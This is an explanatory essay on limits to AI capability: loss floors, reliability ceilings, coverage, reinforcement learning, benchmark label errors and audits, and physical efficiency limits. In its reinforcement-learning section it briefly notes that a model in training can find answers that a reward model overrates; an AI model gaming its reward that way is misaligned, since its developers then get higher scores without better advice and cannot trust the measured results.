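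Models have little left to gain from better prediction. Chinchilla was already within 0.16 nats per token of the loss floor in 2022, according to the refitted scaling law.

The remaining loss is expensive to remove. When developers increase parameters and data in balance, the loss above the floor falls as a power of the training computation *C*. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the relationship as

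$$L - E \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

where *α* and *β* are the exponents for parameters and data. The refitted values are about 0.35 and 0.37, which makes the combined exponent 0.18. Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes about 50 times as much computation. The first halving would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.08 nats, and the next, at 2,500 times the original computation, by only 0.04.

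Even a model at the floor on loss might be no more capable than people. A perfect predictor gives every continuation the probability it has in human writing, so text sampled from it would be statistically identical to human text, including the mistakes. If asked a question that no author could answer, it would give the wrong answers that authors give.

### A proposed ceiling on reliability

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a separate ceiling for each task. Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the desired output. The ceiling is

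$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the prompt, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference, *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the information the prompt provides. If the output has an entropy of 10 bits and the prompt removes 6 of them, *R*\* is 0.6.

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can destroy information but never add any. A model computes its output from the prompt, so the output can't share more information with the desired answer than the prompt does. This is true for a model of any size or design.

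Majumdar divides the missing information into facts that could go into the prompt, such as a medical test result, and matters of taste, which have no fixed value. If 3 of the 4 missing bits in the example are available somewhere, a model that can look them up has a ceiling of 0.9. The ceiling therefore rises when a model can search the web, run a program or ask a question.

The definition also equates reliability with reproducing a particular output. Suppose the only prompt is a request to name any prime number below 100. If people choose the 25 correct answers equally often, the answer has an entropy of 4.64 bits. Because the prompt is always the same, it removes none of this entropy, so *R*\* is zero, yet a model can be right every time by answering 7. Majumdar recognizes this problem for computer code, since many programs can meet the same specification, and avoids it by treating all programs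 that pass the tests as the same output. The same objection weakens the argument for a ceiling in creative writing, because readers usually want a good story rather than a particular one.

As evidence, Majumdar compares writing and mathematics benchmarks. The leading models have similar scores on most of the writing benchmarks, well below the maximum, while on the mathematics benchmarks where scores have converged, the scores are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but writing scores also depend on the judges and on what they count as full marks.

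For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, Majumdar's own ceiling is 1, though these tasks can still be hard. The statement of a theorem determines which proofs are valid, so no information is missing, but finding one may take more computation than anyone has.

### Rare tokens that decide a task

A model's ability can improve greatly while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether a proof works, such as the name of the right theorem. If a better model raises that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on it falls from 2.30 to 0.11 nats. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, the loss falls by only about 0.0002 nats, roughly a seven-hundredth of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the estimated floor. If a proof needs ten such tokens, the chance of getting them all right rises from one in ten billion to 35%.

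The opposite can happen too. A model can lower its loss by learning how websites format dates, without getting any better at reasoning.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied this problem for systems that attempt a task many times and keep the best answer. Success then depends on coverage, which is good if the model rarely gives a good answer far too little probability. With *N* attempts, "far too little" means less than about 1/*N* of the true probability. The table compares two imaginary models on questions with one right answer each:

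| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 1/8 on every question | Almost 1 on 90% of questions, one in a million on the rest |
| Average penalty | 2.08 nats | 1.38 nats |
| Solved in one attempt | 12.5% | 90% |
| Solved within 100 attempts | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does better with one attempt, but Model A does better with 100 attempts if a checker can pick out the right answer.

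Chen and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they trained small models to solve puzzles about networks. The models' predictions kept getting closer to the true probabilities on average, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage was also the better predictor of whether a model would succeed when given many attempts. But Chen and colleagues also proved that training on next-token prediction tends to improve coverage as a side effect, so lower loss is still generally useful.

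### Predicting text and writing it

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short code, and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can make a web page that lists codes, each followed by its original text, by choosing the texts first and then computing their codes. A model that predicts the page from left to right is given each code before the text. To predict the text, it would have to reverse the function, which the page's author could not do.

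More ordinary documents have the same property. A mathematician may spend months finding a proof that then appears directly below the theorem. A scientific paper describes an experiment before giving the results, which researchers learned by running it. A perfect predictor would have to work out the proof or the results from the preceding text. Its output would match human text on average, but a user could choose prompts that no person could complete without months of work.

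A model with this ability would not always show it. If most texts that begin by announcing a proof of a famous conjecture contain a mistake, the model would most likely continue such an opening with a mistaken proof, even if it could find a correct one.

The hash example also describes perfect prediction, which real models may never approach. *quick thoughts on language models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the limit of next-token prediction is far above human ability, but says it is unclear whether scaling up current methods would get close. A real model would fail to reverse the hash. A hard goal also doesn't guarantee learning, since people who try to predict lottery numbers don't get better at it. The hash argument removes the reason to expect a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show that models will pass that level.

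### People and models at next-token prediction

Language models overtook people at next-token prediction while the models were still much worse at most other tasks. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two online games that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, used to compare people with models. In the first, 60 people guessed the next token in passages from web pages and saw the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% accuracy. GPT-3, a model from 2020, reached 56% on the same collection of text. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every player.

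Practice made little difference. Seven players each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may be due to tokens that are only fragments of words, which people find awkward to guess. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

The second game estimated people's loss, which also depends on the probabilities they give to less likely tokens. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 players compared two at a time, one from the original text and one generated by a small model. They estimated the probability that a given token was the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%. The loss estimated from these answers was higher than that of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The estimate is rough, because it covers only 120 cases and some players found the scoring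 confusing. Loss also heavily penalizes overconfidence, so part of the result may reflect people's difficulty with probabilities rather than with language.

More recent evidence points the same way. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as models have improved at predicting words, they have become less useful for explaining how people read. They argue this is because current models predict upcoming words much better than readers do.

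GPT-2 nevertheless wrote less coherently than people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A predictor also needs broad knowledge, such as how common various names are, that has little effect on whether a text makes sense. Models could therefore exceed people at prediction without reaching human-level ability.

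### How loss relates to task performance

Some early results suggested that models suddenly gained abilities, such as arithmetic, once they reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the scoring caused most of these jumps. If a model has an average loss of *ℓ* on the tokens of the right answer, it gives each one a probability of about *e*^(−*ℓ*). An answer of *n* tokens is then entirely right with a probability of about *e*^(−*nℓ*), assuming that errors are independent. For a five-token answer:

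| Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 nats | 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 0.22 | 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Scores rise steeply on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, came from two all-or-nothing scores. With larger test sets, they also found that small GPT models, whose accuracy at arithmetic had looked like zero, did better than chance.

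Scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with gradual ones. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokenizer, so it is not comparable with Chinchilla's floor.

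*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds evidence from models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results on longer sums fell into separate clusters, even when measured on a continuous scale.

Loss is less reliable for forecasting a particular ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as loss fell. On the other 28, it was erratic, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the text used to measure loss could also change which of two training datasets looked better.

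Much of the disagreement comes from comparing models with different training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that training data determined how loss on one dataset related to loss on other datasets and tasks, while model size, tokenizer and design usually mattered little. Lourie, Cho and colleagues conclude that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict those capabilities.

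All these measurements cover losses that models have already reached, so they cannot show whether abilities would level off or new ones would keep appearing as loss approached the floor. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not cross any new thresholds.

### Training for reward

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the goal as maximizing the expected reward,

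$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* is a problem and *y* is the model's answer. The reward *r* is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the maximum is 1.

The entropy of human text doesn't appear in this formula, so it sets no floor for it. A model that always answers 7 when asked for a prime below 100 earns the full reward, although its loss on the varied answers people give would be very high. Some methods also penalize the model for moving too far from its original predictions, but developers choose whether to include this penalty.

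Reinforcement learning has its own possible limits. One is exploration, because a model can learn only from answers it happens to try. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt *i* gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so each attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, only about one group of eight in 1,250 contains a success. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that every step of an answer gets the same score, so the model receives no direct information about which steps were good.

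The original model may therefore limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work which found that such training often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but doesn't increase the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. The paper reports the same pattern in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of competition problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points.

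Cai and colleagues then identified problems that a model could barely solve, or could not solve at all, in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models. The boundary is therefore not fixed, but these models needed outside help to move it. Some successes may be lucky guesses, because two of the three test sets come from a competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

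The quality of the reward matters too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that a program can check a mathematical answer easily and consistently, but mostly can't check whether open-ended advice is helpful. For such advice, developers use a second model trained to imitate human judgments. The model in training can find answers that the second model overrates, so a higher reward may not mean better advice.

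### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was long the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports computer checks by an outside mathematician that also confirmed it.

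Claude could not have learned a proof from its training text, because none was known. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model trained on human writing can do more than the people who wrote it. It is weaker evidence about what training on prediction alone can achieve, because Claude was also trained with reinforcement learning. Alpöge also contributed, guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

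A finished proof does not show how much computation the search used or how many attempts failed, so it is a poor guide to what the next such result will require. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because Lean can reliably reject a wrong proof and one success is enough, however many attempts fail first. A model that advises a patient or manages a company has no such checker, and its mistakes have consequences.

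## Wrong labels and ambiguous questions as ceilings on benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. Even a perfect model may score below 100%, because some questions don't contain enough information to determine the answer (which causes Bayes error) and some answers in the key are wrong (label noise). Both faults are common in well-known benchmarks, and fixing them has raised leading models' scores considerably.

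### Bayes error

Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible predictor when the input does not fully determine the label. Suppose a model has to identify handwritten digits, and among images with a certain blurred shape, 60% are 4s and 40% are 9s. The best strategy for these images is always to answer 4, which is right 60% of the time.

In general, the best predictor chooses the most probable label *y* for each input *x*. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the average of the largest class probability:

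$$A^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y p(y \mid x)\right]$$

If 90% of the images are clear and 10% are blurred in this way, the best possible accuracy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96%, and the Bayes error is 4%. This limit is conditional on the model's input, so a larger model would not lower the Bayes error, though sharper photographs would.

The true probabilities are usually unknown, so *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error from people's uncertainty about the labels. For a yes-or-no question, if a share *c* of annotators say yes, the estimated error is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c*. If ten people split 10–0, 9–1 and 6–4 on three images, the estimate is the average of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, or about 17%. The method needs neither a model nor the images. The results suggested that the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition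 model, had reached or nearly reached the Bayes error on some benchmarks.

However, estimates based on human votes can be too high because careless annotators disagree even about clear images, or too low because there are too few annotators. For example, if three people label an image that is equally likely to be either class, they all agree a quarter of the time and split 2–1 otherwise, so the estimate averages 25% instead of 50%.

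### Label noise

Suppose a share *e* of the answers in a multiple-choice key are wrong, each question has *k* options, and the model's true accuracy is *a*. The model earns a point if it answers correctly and the key is right, which has a probability of *a*(1 − *e*). It also earns a point if it gives a wrong answer that happens to match a wrong key. If its wrong answers fall evenly on the *k* − 1 wrong options, the probability of that is (1 − *a*)*e*/(*k* − 1). The measured score is therefore about

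$$m = a(1-e) + \frac{(1-a)\,e}{k-1}$$

With 6% of the key wrong, a true accuracy of 98% and four options, the score is 0.98 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.06/3, or about 92%. A perfect model would score 94%. The table applies the formula to other models on the same test:

| True accuracy | Measured score | Share of marked errors where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.0% | 6% |
| 80% | 75.6% | 20% |
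| 90% | 84.8% | 36% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 75% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 100% |

A few wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key hardly matter while models are weak, but they cause three-quarters of the apparent errors for a model with 98% accuracy.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the answer key. If the model tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, it will score higher than the formula predicts.

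### Repairing the key or the question

Correcting the answer key removes label noise but leaves the Bayes error unchanged. Suppose a test has 900 clear digits and 100 blurred ones, and the key is wrong for 20 of the clear ones. A perfect model would match the key on 880 clear digits and about 60 blurred ones, a score of 94%. Correcting the 20 labels raises the ceiling to 96%. The labels on the blurred digits may all be correct already, because the people who wrote them knew which digits they meant. Raising the ceiling further would require sharper images or a scoring rule that accepts either plausible answer.

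Exam questions can also leave out necessary information. CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, has a question about the lowest energy of a theoretical magnet. The original wording didn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so even a perfect physicist would have had to guess. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repaired the question by adding the full formula.

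Sometimes the question and the answer key are both sound, but the grading program is faulty. In one example from Ansari and colleagues, a model calculated the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6). The key gave √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the program awarded no points.

### Early audits

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and people then reviewed them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and the true share may be higher because the algorithm could miss errors. Correcting the wrong labels did not change the ranking of models on the benchmarks.

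*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examined MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Reviewers classified the errors in a sample of questions by type, checking the original sources where they could. They found enough errors to justify a separate checked subset, MMLU-Redux. Automatic correction of the questions worked poorly, even when the error type was known.

Researchers have re-examined ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, several times. Its validation set has 50,000 images, each with one of 1,000 labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the original annotators judged only whether one proposed label fitted an image and did not choose among all the labels that might apply. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a phone and a mouse could therefore have "computer mouse" as its only correct answer.

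By 2020 some models were already more accurate than ImageNet's original labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels and found that recent models' answers matched the new labels more often than the original labels did.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough revision so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators relabelled the validation set with help from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

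Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend on the labelling rules. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of about 20%. Volkov and colleagues first tried to label every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then decided to label only what a person notices immediately.

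### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks contain harder questions, which are also harder to check. Epoch AI describes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts review all of them, with models as an additional check:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
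| Correct as written | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The reviewers also corrected faulty explanations, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. Eight models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, about a quarter of the questions compared must have had wrong wording or a wrong answer.

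Smaller audits of HLE also found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HLE-Diamond among the nine tests in the firm's index of model ability.

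Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 apparent model errors they classified, 194 came from faulty questions or answers and 95 from faulty grading. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. The table gives average scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol before and after the repairs:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
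|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The gain on HLE-Physics is harder to interpret than some of the others because the auditors removed faulty questions instead of repairing them. The model earned the equivalent of about 96 points on the original 202 questions and 91 on the remaining 116, so its score rose because the test got shorter. The auditors also reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so a question stayed in the test if the model had matched a wrong answer in the key. CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them.

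The repaired tests also make the model's real mistakes easier to see. On one HLE question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but each time the model added their reciprocals.

### Scores above the ceiling

A score above the estimated ceiling may mean the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is sound, the model probably had information that the questions don't contain. It may have seen the answers during training or learned to make the same mistakes as the answer key.

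SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has faulty tasks, and there is evidence that its answers have leaked. A model receives a description of a bug in real software and has to write a fix that passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and selecting 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, although the description never mentioned that name.

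That percentage is about 82 of the 500 tasks. If they were all impossible and the other tasks were sound, the highest score possible without cheating would be 418, or about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so models appeared to have little room left to improve.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because the scores increasingly measured how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

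There is evidence that image classifiers learn ImageNet's labelling mistakes. Of the 48,114 validation images that show a valid object, about 91.4% have an acceptable original label. EVA-02, an image classifier, matches the original labels on 91.3%, close to the most a perfect classifier could score. But it gets about 3% of the acceptably labelled images wrong, so some of its matches must be with wrong labels. Counts from Volkov and colleagues imply that EVA-02 repeats the original mistake on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled images.

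A classifier can learn such mistakes because ImageNet's training images were labelled the same way as its validation images. One validation photograph of a sidewinder, an American snake, is labelled as the nearly identical Saharan horned viper. If the training images contain the same confusion, a model that repeats it gets a point, while a model that recognizes the sidewinder does not. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scores far lower than EVA-02 on ImageNet overall, but on mislabelled images with one valid label it is right 46% of the time, compared with 36% for EVA-02.

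Once the best models are all near a benchmark's ceiling, their scores no longer distinguish them. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, from its index in September for this reason. Other evaluators measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no built-in maximum.

### Models that corrected the key

Models are now accurate enough to expose mistakes by the experts who test them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

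At first the model seemed to have failed several more problems. When the researchers consulted the physicists who had supplied them, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Because there were only 50 problems, each correction raised the score by two percentage points.

Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so the final key accepts each of the choices the models made. The one problem no model solved was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution requires a loose reading of the question.

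Agreement among models can also reveal errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several models on statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answers in the key, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Other questions in the review were difficult, or depended on an image or another question.

Disagreement with a model is therefore a good reason to check the answer key, but it doesn't show which is right. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators fully or partly accepted the model's answer in about half the cases and rejected it in the rest. Reviewing only disagreements also misses any mistake that the model and the key share, so the corrected score is slightly too high.

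### Faulty questions and unreliable models

Faults in a benchmark can also hide real weaknesses in models, because researchers can easily dismiss the last few errors as label noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from 15 benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity, and called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks. The best models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including elementary-school word problems.

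Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied the same idea to newer models. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. Most people find the questions easy. One example is counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers selected questions that at least one model had got wrong.

Selecting questions that a model fails tends to raise the share of faulty ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions are faulty, and a model fails all of them and 10% of the 950 sound ones. About a third of the 145 questions it fails are then faulty. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of questions and kept the 251 whose first question at least three of four people could solve. They then removed 115 of those groups because of ambiguity, wrong answers or other faults.

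The top five models answered 96–98% of the remaining questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score in the table is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each:

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

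The average for all 16 tries is 86%. More than half of the 14-point shortfall must come from the models rather than from wrong answers in the key. With four tries per question, GPT-6.2 Sol matches the key at least once on 98.4% of questions, so there are at most about nine questions on which it never matches the key. Even if the key were wrong on all nine and each were in a different group, a perfect model would still succeed on 127 of the 136 groups, or 93%.

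This argument applies less to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score of 92.4% is already close to that figure. It fails nearly the same few questions every time, which faulty questions would also cause. For this model, the evidence comes from a review in which Claude Fable 5.2 judged only about 3% of the wrong answers from all 18 models tested to be possibly correct or defensible. Claude Fable 5.2 was one of those models, so the review was not fully independent.

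Human checks are still necessary because a question that most models fail may not be flawed. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one question, in 78 of 108 tries, although they rarely failed the other three in its group. A similar pattern had exposed wrong answers in the key to the statistics exams, but reviewers had checked this question and found it unambiguous.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Individuals answered 91% of the first questions in the final groups correctly, and the reviewer attributed every miss to the person rather than the question. But people and models find different things difficult. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. More reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with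 mistakes in mathematics.

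## Efficiency ratios and measures without a ceiling

A 99% efficient electric motor can hardly become more efficient, but it can still become lighter, cheaper and more powerful. Efficiency has a maximum because it compares an output with an input of the same kind. Power per kilogram and watts per dollar have no maximum in their definitions, although physics may limit them in other ways. Some writers have argued that the ceiling on efficiency must slow economic growth, including any growth from AI.

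### From capped efficiency to slower growth

The physicist Tom Murphy made this argument in *Can Economic Growth Last?*, a 2011 post on the blog Do the Math. He reasons that energy use can't keep growing at its historical rate of 2.9% a year, because the waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred years. Once energy use stops growing, the economy could grow only by doing more with each unit of energy.

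Murphy estimated that overall efficiency was improving by about 1% a year. Roughly two-thirds of American energy went through heat engines that were 15–40% efficient, and the Carnot limit allowed that efficiency to double at most. Larger improvements elsewhere would save less energy overall. For example, replacing every furnace and water heater with perfect heat pumps would cut the energy they use tenfold, but they account for a tenth of all energy use, so the total would fall by only 9%. Murphy therefore expected overall efficiency to roughly double, which would take 70 years at 1% a year. Even if it tripled or quadrupled, the improvement would still end, only later.

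This estimate depends on where the energy comes from. Murphy compared a petrol car that is 20% efficient with an electric one that is 70% efficient. If the electricity comes from a fuel-burning plant that is 40% efficient, the electric car's overall efficiency drops to 25%. If it comes from wind or sunlight, no heat engine is involved, and most of the 3.5-fold gain remains.

Lighting supports Murphy's view that measures with a ceiling can quickly run out of room to improve. In 2011 LEDs gave 60–80 lumens (a unit of visible light) per watt, while an ideal lamp that imitates daylight would give 251. Household bulbs that give about 210 have been on sale since 2021.

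In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), Vinding used efficiency limits as one of several arguments against forecasts that growth will become orders of magnitude faster. The examples were motors with efficiencies of around 90% and solar panels above 40%. The solar figure fits laboratory cells with several junctions under concentrated sunlight, which have a limit of up to 87%, so their efficiency could still double. Vinding also wrote that the computation used to train the largest AI models seemed to have stopped growing after 2018, but it later grew enormously.

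In an online discussion of a later essay by Vinding, a commenter called such examples cherry-picked and gave counterexamples. The commenter said that a typical field turns only about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food, and that producing food from animals is about ten times less efficient. Rock-crushing machines were said to be about 1% efficient, and heat pumps to deliver about four times the energy they use, when the limit is about 30 times. Vinding replied that the examples showed key technologies near their limits and were not meant to be typical.

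Both points can be true, because the effect on growth depends on how much of the economy relies on each technology and whether efficiency is what limits that technology. A factory with 99%-efficient motors can't save much more electricity by improving them, but it can install twice as many.

### Heat pumps and ratios above 100%

A heat pump moves heat from a cold place to a warmer one. One that uses 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity to bring in 3 kilowatt-hours of heat from outdoor air delivers 4 kilowatt-hours indoors. Its coefficient of performance, the ratio of heat delivered to electricity used, is 4, or 400%. The ratio can exceed 100% because it leaves out the heat from outdoors. If we count that heat as an input, energy output equals energy input, as conservation of energy requires.

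The second law of thermodynamics still sets a maximum. Suppose the pump takes heat *Q*꜀ from outdoors at absolute temperature *T*꜀ and delivers heat *Q*ₕ at *T*ₕ, using work *W* = *Q*ₕ − *Q*꜀. Total entropy can't fall, so *Q*꜀/*T*꜀ can be at most *Q*ₕ/*T*ₕ. Therefore

$$\frac{Q_h}{W} \le \frac{T_h}{T_h - T_c}$$

This is the Carnot limit for a heat engine turned upside down. It is a conditional limit that rises as the two temperatures get closer:

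| Outdoor temperature | Limit when heating air to 20°C | Limit when heating water to 45°C |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 29.3 | 9.1 |
| 0°C | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| −10°C | 9.8 | 5.8 |

The choice of temperatures explains why Murphy put heat pumps within a factor of two or three of their limit, while the commenter's figures imply a factor of seven. The commenter used the difference between the room and the outside air, but radiators have to be warmer than the room they heat. If they need water at 45°C, a coefficient of 4 on a 10°C day is within a factor of 2.3 of the limit. Larger radiators work with cooler water, which raises the limit without any change to the heat pump.

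### Motors and solar cells measured two ways

The same technology can be near its limit on one measure and improving rapidly on another:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car motor: peak efficiency | about 97% (2011) | under 100% | at most 1.03 times |
| Car motor: peak power per kilogram | 1.4 kW (2011) | 59 kW (2025) | about 40 times |
| Silicon solar cell: record efficiency | about 17% (mid-1970s) | 28.3% (2026) | 1.7 times |
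| Solar module: price per watt | about $100 (mid-1970s) | about $0.10 (2025) | about 1,000 times |

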